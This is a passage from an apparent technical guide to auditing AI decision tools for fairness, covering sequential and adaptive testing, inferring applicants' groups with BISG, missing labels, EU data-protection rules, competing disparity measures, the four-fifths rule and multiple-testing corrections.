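With a stake of 0.2 on group A against C, the money grows by 20% when the person from A passes and the one from C doesn't, shrinks by 20% in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same pass rate, the expected change is zero whatever the stake. In that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20, no matter how long the auditor continues, so the auditor can stop at any time.

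If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a stake of 0.2 makes the money grow by about 1% per pair on average, and it typically reaches £20 after about 300 pairs. That is the best stake for those rates, but in practice the auditor has to learn it from the data, so reaching £20 takes longer. If the gap between the rates is half as large, the test needs roughly four times as many pairs.

Chugg and colleagues compared this betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected tests occasionally detected a disparity sooner, but only where their false-alarm rate was above 50%. Corrected tests were usually slower than betting. The betting method also works when the sample over-represents some people, provided the auditor knows or can estimate by how much. A large adjustment for over-representation delays the result.

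An auditor who watches many groups faces the multiple-testing problem again. With ten groups, the standard correction raises the target for each from £20 to £200. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to combine the evidence from all the groups instead. If the groups' data are independent, the auditor can multiply the winnings from each group, so ten groups with £1.40 each give about £29, which is enough to trigger an alarm. This works well when many groups show a problem. When only one does, losses in the other nine can cancel out its winnings, so the paper combines multiplication with a method that suits isolated problems. An alarm from the combined evidence shows a problem in at least one group, but not necessarily which one.

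### Choosing the most informative cases

Adaptive sampling uses the system's answers so far to choose the next case. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began the theoretical study of this approach for differences in selection rates. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues developed a version for language models in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026). The auditor starts with a small stratified sample, then trains two small models that approximately reproduce the answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor next queries the cases on which these two models disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close.

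The researchers measured the gap between groups in how well a system ranked positive cases above negative ones. They first tested their method on online comments, using a hate-speech detector they had deliberately biased. It came within 0.02 of the true gap after an average of 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for stratified sampling. When GPT-4.1-mini predicted occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and stratified sampling needed 1,748. The reduction in queries was smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable. For the biographies, the method then needed 148 queries, compared with 212 for stratified sampling.

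The figure of 5,956 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On the biographies, the adaptive method was less accurate than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, so it would be a poor choice for a very small audit. Its range of possible gaps isn't a guaranteed confidence interval when the small models differ greatly from the audited system. The auditor needs a large pool of cases with known groups and correct answers before starting, so the method reduces the number of queries but not the labelling. Because the method deliberately chooses unusual cases, their simple average doesn't describe applicants.

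### Sharing an audit among several auditors

One auditor may not have enough cases, while several hospitals, employers or charities each have some. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) simulated 20 auditors who queried a language model with their own private cases and shared only counts. In one test, the model flagged 20.8% of comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims, a true disparity of 22.8 percentage points.

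Each auditor sent 300 queries per round. When auditors never reused a comment, those with few comments ran out while the others continued, and the final estimate matched the true figure. When they drew with replacement, so a comment could come up again, the estimate was −0.151 after the first round and −0.157 at the end, which understated the disparity by almost a third.

The error arose because every auditor kept contributing 300 queries per round, so a small collection counted as much as a large one. Drawing with replacement isn't biased in itself. Suppose one auditor holds 9,000 job applications and another holds 1,000. A tool passes 50% of group A and 30% of group C in the first collection, and 40% of each group in the second. If both collections have the same mix of groups, the true gap is 18 percentage points. With equal numbers of queries from each auditor, the estimate is 10 points,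 and more queries won't improve it. When the 20 auditors' collections were nearly alike, the error was at most 0.001. Weighting each auditor's counts by the size of its collection should also remove the bias.

Averaging the auditors' separate estimates doesn't solve the problem either, because their collections contain different shares of each group. Biswas and colleagues therefore add up the auditors' counts before calculating any rates. This makes the audit vulnerable to false counts. Without a defence, two dishonest auditors could make the model in this test appear fair. The proposed defence gives less weight to an auditor whose new counts are inconsistent with its earlier ones. In the tests on biographies, it cut the share of successful attacks from 97% to 3%. But when the true disparity on the comments was −0.060, barely outside the tolerance of 0.05, attacks still succeeded 78% of the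 time.

### What to report when a group is too small

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage. With 34 members, rejecting all of them is still too likely to happen by chance. If the system rejects half of people overall, a group of ten is enough, provided at least nine are rejected.

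One recommended method for small groups is a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption that every possible pass rate is equally plausible. If only ten women over 55 from group C applied and the tool passed two, the 95% interval for their pass rate would run from 6% to 52%. That interval is too wide for the auditor to draw a conclusion about fairness, but it is more informative than "no significant difference".

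*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) adds a third verdict, "Insufficient Information", to pass and fail. An auditor who tolerates a gap of 5 points could pass a group if the whole interval for its gap lies within the tolerance, fail it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise report insufficient information. Among the screening tool's first 1,000 applicants, the interval ran from about 0 to 20 points for group C and from 3.5 to 16.5 points for group B. Both intervals include 5 points, so the verdict for both groups would be insufficient information, even though group B's gap was significantly different from zero.

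The minimum group size is a matter of judgement. Ferrara and colleagues switch from the ordinary test to the Bayesian interval when either the group or everyone else has fewer than 30 passes or fewer than 30 rejections. A minimum percentage is less sensible because it can exclude large groups. New York City, for example, lets auditors exclude any group below 2%, which could be almost 4,000 people if there are 200,000 applicants. Merging small groups gives a larger sample but can hide opposite results within it. Collecting more cases is better, for example from later months or from other employers that use the same tool and cut-off.

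The auditor may also not know which small groups to look for. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes a method that sorts cases by a characteristic such as age, adds up the model's errors in that order, and checks whether the running total drifts further than chance would explain. The auditor should then use fresh cases to confirm any group found this way.

A report entry for a small group should give the raw counts, the interval for the gap and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected. For group C in the first 1,000 applications, it could read: "The tool passed 30 of 100 applicants, a rate 10 percentage points below group A's (95% interval: about 0 to 20). With this many applicants, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points, and only a 50% chance of detecting one of 10. The verdict is insufficient information."

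## Finding out which group each person belongs to

The calculations so far have assumed that the auditor knows who belongs to groups A, B and C, but often nobody has recorded this. The employer may never have asked, applicants may have declined to answer, or the law may restrict the question. For example, US lenders must not discriminate by race, but they generally can't ask applicants their race. Mortgages are an exception, and lenders must ask (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*).

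### Five sources of group labels

| Source | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Applicants state their own group on a form | Those who don't answer may differ from those who do |
| Linked records | The auditor matches applicants to records that already contain their group | Misses people who have no record or have changed their name |
| Trusted third party | An outside body matches its own labels to the tool's decisions and returns only counts | Few bodies hold suitable labels, and they need a legal basis to use them |
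| Human annotation | People judge each applicant's group from a photograph or CV | Records how others see the applicant |
| Inference | Software estimates the group from a name and address | Makes more mistakes for some groups than for others |

Self-report is usually the best choice, because ethnicity is largely a matter of how people identify themselves. The employer should put the questions on a separate form that neither the tool nor the recruiters can see. It should give people the form when they apply, since applicants the tool has already rejected have little reason to answer a later survey.

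The employer could send a trusted third party a code and a decision for each of its 1,000 applicants and get back results such as "group C: 30 of 100 passed". Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, suggests national statistics offices as a possible source of anonymised data. Human annotation suits a narrower question, such as whether recruiters react to the applicants' photographs, because what matters there is the group each applicant appears to belong to.

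### Inferring a group from a surname and an address

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts that share for where the person lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a group, s is the surname, and g is the place. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that place, and the sum runs over all groups. The surname figures come from the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 156,621 surnames that occur at least 100 times.

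According to DRG News (2026), 91% of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic in that census. Suppose a Ms Garcia lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in every 100,000 Hispanic Americans and 5 in every 100,000 other Americans. The calculation gives 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 for Hispanic and 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 for non-Hispanic, so the probability that she is Hispanic is 0.91/1.36, or 67%. If the neighbourhood figures were reversed, the probability would be 98%.

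The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is often untrue, for example because relatives live near each other.

American regulators used BISG to infer borrowers' race in a series of car-loan enforcement actions that began with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support actions with large legal and financial consequences. In *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014), the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defended the method as more accurate than using surname or place alone.

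### How often the inference is wrong

Xin and colleagues compared inferred race with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. They used a version of BISG that adds first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Self-reported group | Voters | Labelled correctly | Labelled White | Share of people with this label who belong to the group |
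|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% | 20% |

Overall, 81% of the labels were right, but the method labelled 140,072 Black voters as White. The 74% for Black voters in the last column means that about a quarter of the people labelled Black were not Black. It does not count the third of Black voters whom the method missed.

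*STRATA* (2025) cites a lower overall error rate for BISG, 15.1% among Florida voters, but reports that the method often labels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White. Accuracy also varies with age and sex. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn's members, notes that BISG reportedly works less well for younger people, a drawback for an audit of job applicants. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) notes that a woman who marries someone of another race and takes his surname tends to be labelled as his race.

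### How wrong labels hide or exaggerate a gap

The tool passed 240 of the 600 applicants from group A (40%) and 30 of the 100 from group C (30%). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so group C's is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact.

Now suppose the auditor infers the groups, and the software labels 30 people from C as A and 30 people from A as C. If these mistakes are unrelated to who passed, the group labelled C contains 70 people with a 30% pass rate and 30 with a 40% pass rate, for a combined rate of 33%. The rate for those labelled A is 39.5%. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 6.5, and the impact ratio has risen to 0.84, so the tool now appears to satisfy the rule.

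Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, derive the general result for two groups in one place:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "C" labels that are wrong − share of "A" labels that are wrong)

In the example this is 10 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 6.5. The formula holds if, within each group, people's names are unrelated to their results.

When the mistakes are related to the results, the gap can grow instead. Suppose the 30 people from C whom the software labels A live in affluent areas and 15 of them passed, while the 30 people from A whom it labels C live in poor areas and 8 of them passed. The auditor would then find pass rates of 23% for "C" and 41% for "A", an 18-point gap from the same number of wrong labels.

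Both effects appeared when Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average monthly car insurance premiums. Based on self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters. Random-looking mistakes alone would have cut that difference to $1.71, but the inferred labels raised it to $3.42. For Hispanic voters, the inferred labels slightly reduced the difference, from $3.55 to $3.32. The likely reason is that place affects both the label and the premium. Premiums in this dataset varied only by postcode, age and sex, so place probably mattered more than it would for a screening tool. *STRATA* cites a study of small-business lending, which found that such errors could bias the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

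### Using probabilities instead of labels

If ten people each have a 70% chance of being White, a rule that picks each person's most likely group labels all ten White, although about three probably aren't. Chasalow and colleagues found that this rule overstated the White share of Florida's voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

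An auditor could therefore count 67% of Ms Garcia's result towards Hispanic applicants and 33% towards everyone else. But this gives the right gap between groups only if people with the same surname and neighbourhood pass at the same rate whatever their group, which comes close to assuming that the discrimination the auditor is looking for doesn't exist. A method called BIRDiE instead assumes that surnames are unrelated to results among people of the same group and place. When McCartan, Fisher and colleagues tested it on North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

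BIRDiE's assumption is a poor fit for hiring tools that read applicants' names and score foreign-sounding ones lower, because the surname then affects the result directly. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* predicts that the bias from married names will persist under BIRDiE, because women who marry across racial lines may differ in other ways from women who don't.

In Dublin the auditor couldn't use standard BISG, because few countries publish surnames by ethnic group. Chasalow and colleagues replace the surname table with lists of typical names, which a language model can write, and use data on where each group lives to turn the lists into probabilities of group membership. In Florida this nearly matched BISG for White and Hispanic voters but did worse for Black and Asian voters. A list alone would be unreliable, since only 17% of Florida voters with a surname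 on the model's Asian list were Asian, partly because the list included "Lee". Groups that share many names are also harder to tell apart. If nobody knows where each group lives, a variant of the method can estimate that from the lists, but it assumes that no member of one group has a name on another group's list. This condition would be hard to meet for English and Irish people, the paper's own example.

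### When some labels are missing

Suppose the tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group and 100 of the 200 known to belong to another. The selection rates are 40% and 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.8. But another 50 applicants didn't state their group.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far the missing labels could move the result. If a group has n known members, of whom the tool selected s, and x people have no label, then:

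s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower bound supposes that all the unlabelled people belong to this group and the tool rejected every one of them. The upper bound supposes that it selected them all. Here the bounds are 40/150 (27%) and 90/150 (60%). With the other group's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.2. (Above 1, this group would have the higher rate.)

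It is unlikely that all 50 people belong to one group. The table gives some less extreme assumptions.

| What the auditor assumes about the 50 | Group's rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All belong to this group; other rate fixed | 27% to 60% | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| A third (17) belong to it, as among labelled applicants; other rate fixed | 34% to 49% | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| The tool selected 20 and rejected 30, and any of them may belong to it; other rate fixed | 31% to 50% | 0.62 to 1.00 |
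| As in the row above, but everyone else joins the other group | 31% to 50% | 0.56 to 1.15 |

The second row depends on the assumption that people who withhold their group have the same mix of groups as those who state it. Gerchick and colleagues doubt this. In published New York City audits, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 without this assumption, compared with 28% with it.

An auditor with the decision log should normally use the last row. The log records what happened to the unlabelled applicants, so the auditor need not assume that the tool rejected them all. Holding the other group's rate fixed is also artificial, because anyone who doesn't belong to one group belongs to another.

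These bounds don't account for chance, so the report should also give a confidence interval. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) argues that readers need a baseline to tell the effect of missing labels apart from ordinary variation in an audit's results.

### What EU law allows

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits using "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex aren't on the list, so auditors can usually get them more easily. Explicit consent can lift the prohibition, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. A job applicant, for instance, may not feel free to refuse. Inferring ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the prohibition, since the result is still information about someone's ethnicity.

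The AI Act contains an exception for bias testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and widened it. A provider of a high-risk system may use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if it meets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
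2. The provider puts technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
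6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

A provider can make a good case that it meets the first condition. Synthetic data understated disparities in the simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues, and van Bekkum points out that a provider needs a sample of real sensitive data to generate realistic synthetic data.

The fourth condition complicates independent audits because the article doesn't specify whether an outside auditor is one of the "other parties". To be cautious, the provider can keep the labels and either give the auditor counts or let the auditor direct the calculation without seeing individual records, but this makes it harder to catch a provider that miscounts.

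Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, under the same conditions. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Van Bekkum uses the dating app Breeze to show why the old rule was too narrow. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in 2023 that Breeze had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination, but the old exception didn't cover Breeze because dating apps aren't high-risk systems.

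The new paragraph, Article 4a(2), lets an employer collect ethnicity data to check its screening tool for bias, but doesn't require the employer to run that check.

### The privacy objection

A file of applicants' ethnicities, religions or sexual orientations could leak, or someone could use it to discriminate. The people in the file bear this risk, while most of the benefit goes to later applicants. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection bodies supported a wider exception in principle but warned of abuse. For systems that aren't high-risk, they wanted the exception limited to cases where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The European Commission had proposed to require only that processing such data be "necessary". The two bodies asked for "strictly necessary", and the final law uses that wording.

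The main reply is that measuring a disparity between groups requires some information about who belongs to them. Van Bekkum gives the example of a government agency that looks for student-grant fraud using each student's age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. The agency doesn't use ethnicity, but it can't tell whether these criteria disadvantage an ethnic group unless it knows the ethnicity of at least some students. The data protection bodies accept part of this argument, acknowledging that undetected bias may pose a wider risk to the people a system is later used to judge.

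This reply is convincing, but it justifies less data collection than it might seem to. The auditor can calculate selection rates from the number of passes and rejections in each group, and the provider can produce those counts without keeping a permanent file of names. A random sample may be enough for a large group, but the provider may need to collect everyone's answers for a small group such as C. The auditor should check and save the counts before the provider deletes the individual labels, because nobody can recalculate the counts afterwards.

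## Measuring disparities in the system's decisions

Once the auditor has a sample and knows or can estimate each person's group, the calculations are short. But there are several reasonable measures of disparity, and the same tool can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each measure shows

In group B, the screening tool passed 70 of 100 suitable applicants and 20 of 200 unsuitable ones. Suppose that in group A it passed 200 of 250 suitable applicants and 40 of 350 unsuitable ones.

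| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate difference | 240/600 = 40% | 90/300 = 30% | 10 points | How many more people in every 100 pass? |
| Impact ratio | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | What fraction of A's chance of passing does B have? |
| Gap in false negative rates | 50/250 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% | 10 points | Does the tool reject suitable people from one group more often? |
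| Gap in false positive rates | 40/350 = 11% | 20/200 = 10% | 1 point | Does it pass unsuitable people from one group more often? |
| Gap in precision | 200/240 = 83% | 70/90 = 78% | 5 points | Is a pass equally good evidence that someone is suitable? |

The scores behind these decisions are calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. The auditor can check this by sorting scores into bands. If 65% of the applicants from A who scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were suitable, but only 50% of those from B, the score overstates group B's suitability relative to group A's. Precision is a cruder check because it combines everyone above the cut-off. It can differ between groups even when the score is calibrated, for example if most of the people who passed from one group scored just over 0.5.

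The selection-rate difference and the impact ratio use the same two rates but can make a disparity look very different. If a tool passes 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is 0.5. If it passes 99% and 98%, the difference is still one point but the ratio is 0.99, even though the tool rejects people in the second group twice as often. A report should always include the rates themselves.

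All the measures except the first two depend on knowing who was suitable. For rejected applicants, the auditor can ask recruiters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, but the error rates are then only as accurate as the recruiters' judgement.

### When size and significance disagree

As with datasets, a large disparity may not be statistically significant, and a significant one may be small.

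| People selected | Difference (95% interval) | Impact ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 and 40 of 100 | 10 points (−4 to 24) | 0.80 (0.59 to 1.09) | 0.16 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 2 points (0.6 to 3.4) | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99) | 0.005 |

An auditor who looked only at p-values would report the two-point gap and ignore the ten-point one. The two-point gap is almost certainly real. It makes little difference to any one applicant's chances, but it means 200 fewer people selected out of 10,000. The ten-point gap would matter a good deal if it were real, but the sample is too small to tell.

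An equivalence test with a tolerance of five points would pass the two-point gap and reach no verdict on the ten-point one.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule depends only on the size of a disparity. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission included the rule in its 1972 guidelines. It became federal policy on 25 August 1978, when the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies published *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small.

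The rule is easy to apply and needs no statistics. In 2023 EEOC's *Title VII and AI* discussed how the existing law on adverse impact applies to selection tools that use AI. But the rule has several weaknesses when someone applies it mechanically:

- It ignores chance. If a tool passes everyone with a probability of 50%, and two groups have 20 applicants each, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time.
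- It allows larger gaps when the tool passes most people. If the highest rate is 90%, another group can have a rate of 72% and satisfy the rule, although the tool rejects 28% of that group and only 10% of the other.
- The comparison depends on the group with the highest rate, which may be tiny. If a fourth group had five applicants and the tool passed four, group A's impact ratio would drop from 1 to 0.5.
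- It can miss disparities that build up. Three stages of hiring with a ratio of 0.9 each satisfy the rule separately, but the overall ratio is 0.73.

The EEOC has approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote was 2–1 on 8 December 2026, and that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. American employers therefore still have a reason to measure selection rates, but an auditor who uses the 0.8 threshold should now describe it as a convention and explain the choice.

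### Why the measures conflict

Suppose groups X and Y have 1,000 applicants each. Half of group X and a quarter of group Y are suitable (the groups' base rates). In both groups, the tool passes 80% of suitable applicants (its true positive rate), and 80% of the applicants it passes are suitable (its precision).

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 500 | 250 |
| Suitable people who pass | 400 | 200 |
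| Everyone who passes | 500 | 250 |
| Unsuitable people who pass | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 50/750 = 6.7% |

Nobody chose the false positive rates in the last row. They follow from the other figures:

false positive rate = base rate/(1 − base rate) × true positive rate × (1 − precision)/precision

With the true positive rate and precision fixed at 0.8, the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group X and 1/3 for group Y, so their false positive rates are 20% and 6.7%. The provider could raise group Y's rate to 20% by passing another 100 unsuitable people from Y, but precision for Y would then fall to 200/350, or 57%.

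The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. These three measures also stop conflicting if the tool makes no mistakes, but it would still pass 50% of group X and 25% of group Y, an impact ratio of 0.5. Huang and Hooker cite general proofs that no system can satisfy several of the standard criteria at once when base rates differ.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Its supplier, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

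### Which measure should govern

People who favour equal selection rates often distrust the labels used to measure errors. If past managers judged group B unfairly, an error rate based on their judgements will repeat the unfairness, whereas calculating a selection rate doesn't require those judgements. The usual objection is that a tool can equalise selection rates by choosing well in group A and at random in group B.

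Supporters of equal false negative rates argue that suitable applicants should have the same chance of passing whatever their group. This principle is attractive for hiring, where wrongly rejected people bear most of the harm. For benefit fraud detection, the false positive rate matters more, because wrong accusations harm innocent people.

Calibration matters most to the people who use the scores. A recruiter can't use a score sensibly if 0.7 means different things for different groups. But a calibrated score can still ignore differences between individuals. Suppose a tool ignored CVs and gave every applicant the average suitability of people in their district. If the groups were equally suitable within each district, the score would be calibrated, but a talented applicant from a district with a low average would still get a low score.

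Another approach compares similar individuals. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, match people with similar merits and check whether those in areas where more of the protected group lives get worse outcomes. This avoids penalising a system simply because base rates differ, but someone has to decide which merits make two people comparable. Jafta and colleagues leave that to the regulator, advised by experts and the people affected.

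Huang and Hooker want auditors to test whatever measure the relevant regulator enforces, because a finding on another measure may be irrelevant to compliance. This is right for a compliance audit but less satisfactory in general, since a law that requires only impact ratios does not protect suitable applicants from a high false negative rate.

For the screening tool, selection rates should probably come first because they cover every applicant and don't depend on the employer's idea of suitability. The false negative gap should come next, and calibration becomes important if recruiters see the scores. Whichever measure takes priority, the report should give the others too.

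### Adjusting for legitimate factors

Pass rates may differ between groups because the groups applied for different jobs. If the tool passes half of all warehouse applicants and a fifth of all office applicants, whatever their group, the group that applies more often for office jobs will have the lower overall pass rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
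| Office jobs | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All jobs | 240 of 600 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |

The whole ten-point gap comes from the mix of jobs. When there are many factors to account for, the auditor can use a regression, which estimates each person's chance of passing from their group and the other factors together. The adjusted gap is the difference between groups that remains after accounting for those other factors.

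An adjustment can remove discrimination from the figures while leaving it in the decisions. The extreme case is adjusting for the tool's own score. Everyone who scores 0.5 or more passes, so people with the same score always get the same decision, and the adjusted gap is zero however biased the score is. Adjusting for a previous manager's rating is a milder version of the same mistake if managers rated group B unfairly. Adjusting for applicants' choice of job may also hide discrimination if the employer advertised warehouse jobs mainly to group A.

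Before adjusting a gap for a factor, the auditor should ask whether the factor matters for the job and whether unequal treatment could have produced it. Jafta and colleagues use location to illustrate how much depends on context. It is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance, because some places flood more, but it is not a legitimate reason for a lender to lower an applicant's credit score merely for living in a poor neighbourhood. The report should give both the raw and the adjusted gap, so that a reader who rejects the adjustment can see how much it changed the result.

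**Insurance prices in Illinois.** Huang and Hooker did an adjusted audit of prices, using car insurance quotes that ProPublica had collected from 34 insurers in 923 zip codes. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. In zip codes where most residents were not white, average premiums were 35.5% higher than elsewhere ($482 versus $356), but insurers' average losses were only 11.6% higher.

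The researchers adjusted for those losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to show through equivalence tests that the remaining gap was within $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and, as a ratio, between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed, with adjusted gaps of $34 to $158 a year.

The choice of measure affected some of these verdicts. Garrison, the insurer with the smallest gap, charged 9% more in the mostly non-white zip codes. That was well within the ratio limit, and Garrison failed only because its $34 gap exceeded the dollar limit of $18.51. The ratio limit, a rule of thumb for hiring, appears too loose for prices, since it alone would have allowed a surcharge of about $92 on the average premium.

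Huang and Hooker also found a fault in the usual way of calculating margins of error. Analysts normally treat the variation that a regression doesn't explain as chance. But a pricing algorithm gives the same quote every time, so the unexplained variation arises only because the regression is simpler than the algorithm. The corrected margins of error were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. The correction didn't change the main conclusions because the gaps were so large.

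The test for proxies estimates how strongly prices follow a factor such as local losses, then adds the racial make-up of the zip code to the model and estimates that relationship again. If the estimate shifts, the factor was partly standing in for race. The usual formula treats the two estimates as independent, and by that formula none of the 34 shifts was significant. With the correct formula, all 34 were significant, and 16 exceeded the researchers' 10% minimum. That minimum is a matter of judgement, and some insurers were close to it. Geico Indemnity was just over at 10.2%, and Metropolitan Group was just under at 9.3%.

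The study doesn't prove that any insurer discriminated. The loss figures were averages across all insurers for 2012–2014, while the quotes were from 2017, so part of the gap may reflect risks that the adjustment missed.

**False alarms from incomplete adjustment.** An incomplete adjustment can make fair decisions look unfair, and a larger sample can make this error more common. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities in which they knew whether decisions were fair. The protected group lived mainly in certain areas, and bad outcomes clustered in some places for reasons unrelated to the group or to anyone's merits, as they might around a weak local job market.

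The audit compared each city's disparity with the disparities expected by chance under a model of fair decisions. When the model included only individual merit as a legitimate cause of differences, the audit wrongly flagged as unfair 11.0% of fair cities with 400 people, 16.4% with 800 and 21.4% with 1,600. With the true model, the rates were 4.4%, 5.2% and 5.0%. In some cities, clusters with innocent causes happened to overlap with the areas where the protected group lived. Larger samples measured that overlap more precisely, which made the audit with the merit-only model more likely to flag it as unfairness.

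Allowing for more local variation reduces these false alarms but also hides real unfairness. Among unfair cities of 800 people, the audit detected 46.6% when legitimate variation was mapped on a coarse 3 × 3 grid. It detected 14.6% with a finer 5 × 5 grid, because the finer map absorbed the unfair pattern as if it were legitimate variation. The data can't show which grid is right, so someone has to decide how much local variation is legitimate, preferably before seeing the outcomes.

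The simulations are also evidence against universal thresholds. A threshold of 0.0441, taken from other fair cities, misclassified a fair city with a disparity score of 0.0468 and an unfair city with a score of 0.0405. Comparing each city with its own fair model classified both correctly. But this method detected only 22.4% of unfair cities when the auditor had to estimate people's merits and the make-up of each area, as in practice, so a pass would be weak evidence of fairness.

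### Searching across intersectional groups

As with gaps in a dataset, a disparity may appear only when characteristics are combined. A tool might pass 40% of women, 40% of men and 40% of group C, but only 20% of the women in group C and 60% of the men in that group. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 intersectional groups to check.

If the auditor tests all 14 at the 5% level and the tool is fair to every one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, assuming the tests are independent. Three common corrections reduce this risk. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0037, 0.008 and 0.012, and the other ten are above 0.05.

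| Correction | Rule | Groups flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Flag p-values up to 0.05/14 = 0.0036 | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on; stop at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/14; flag the k smallest | 4 |

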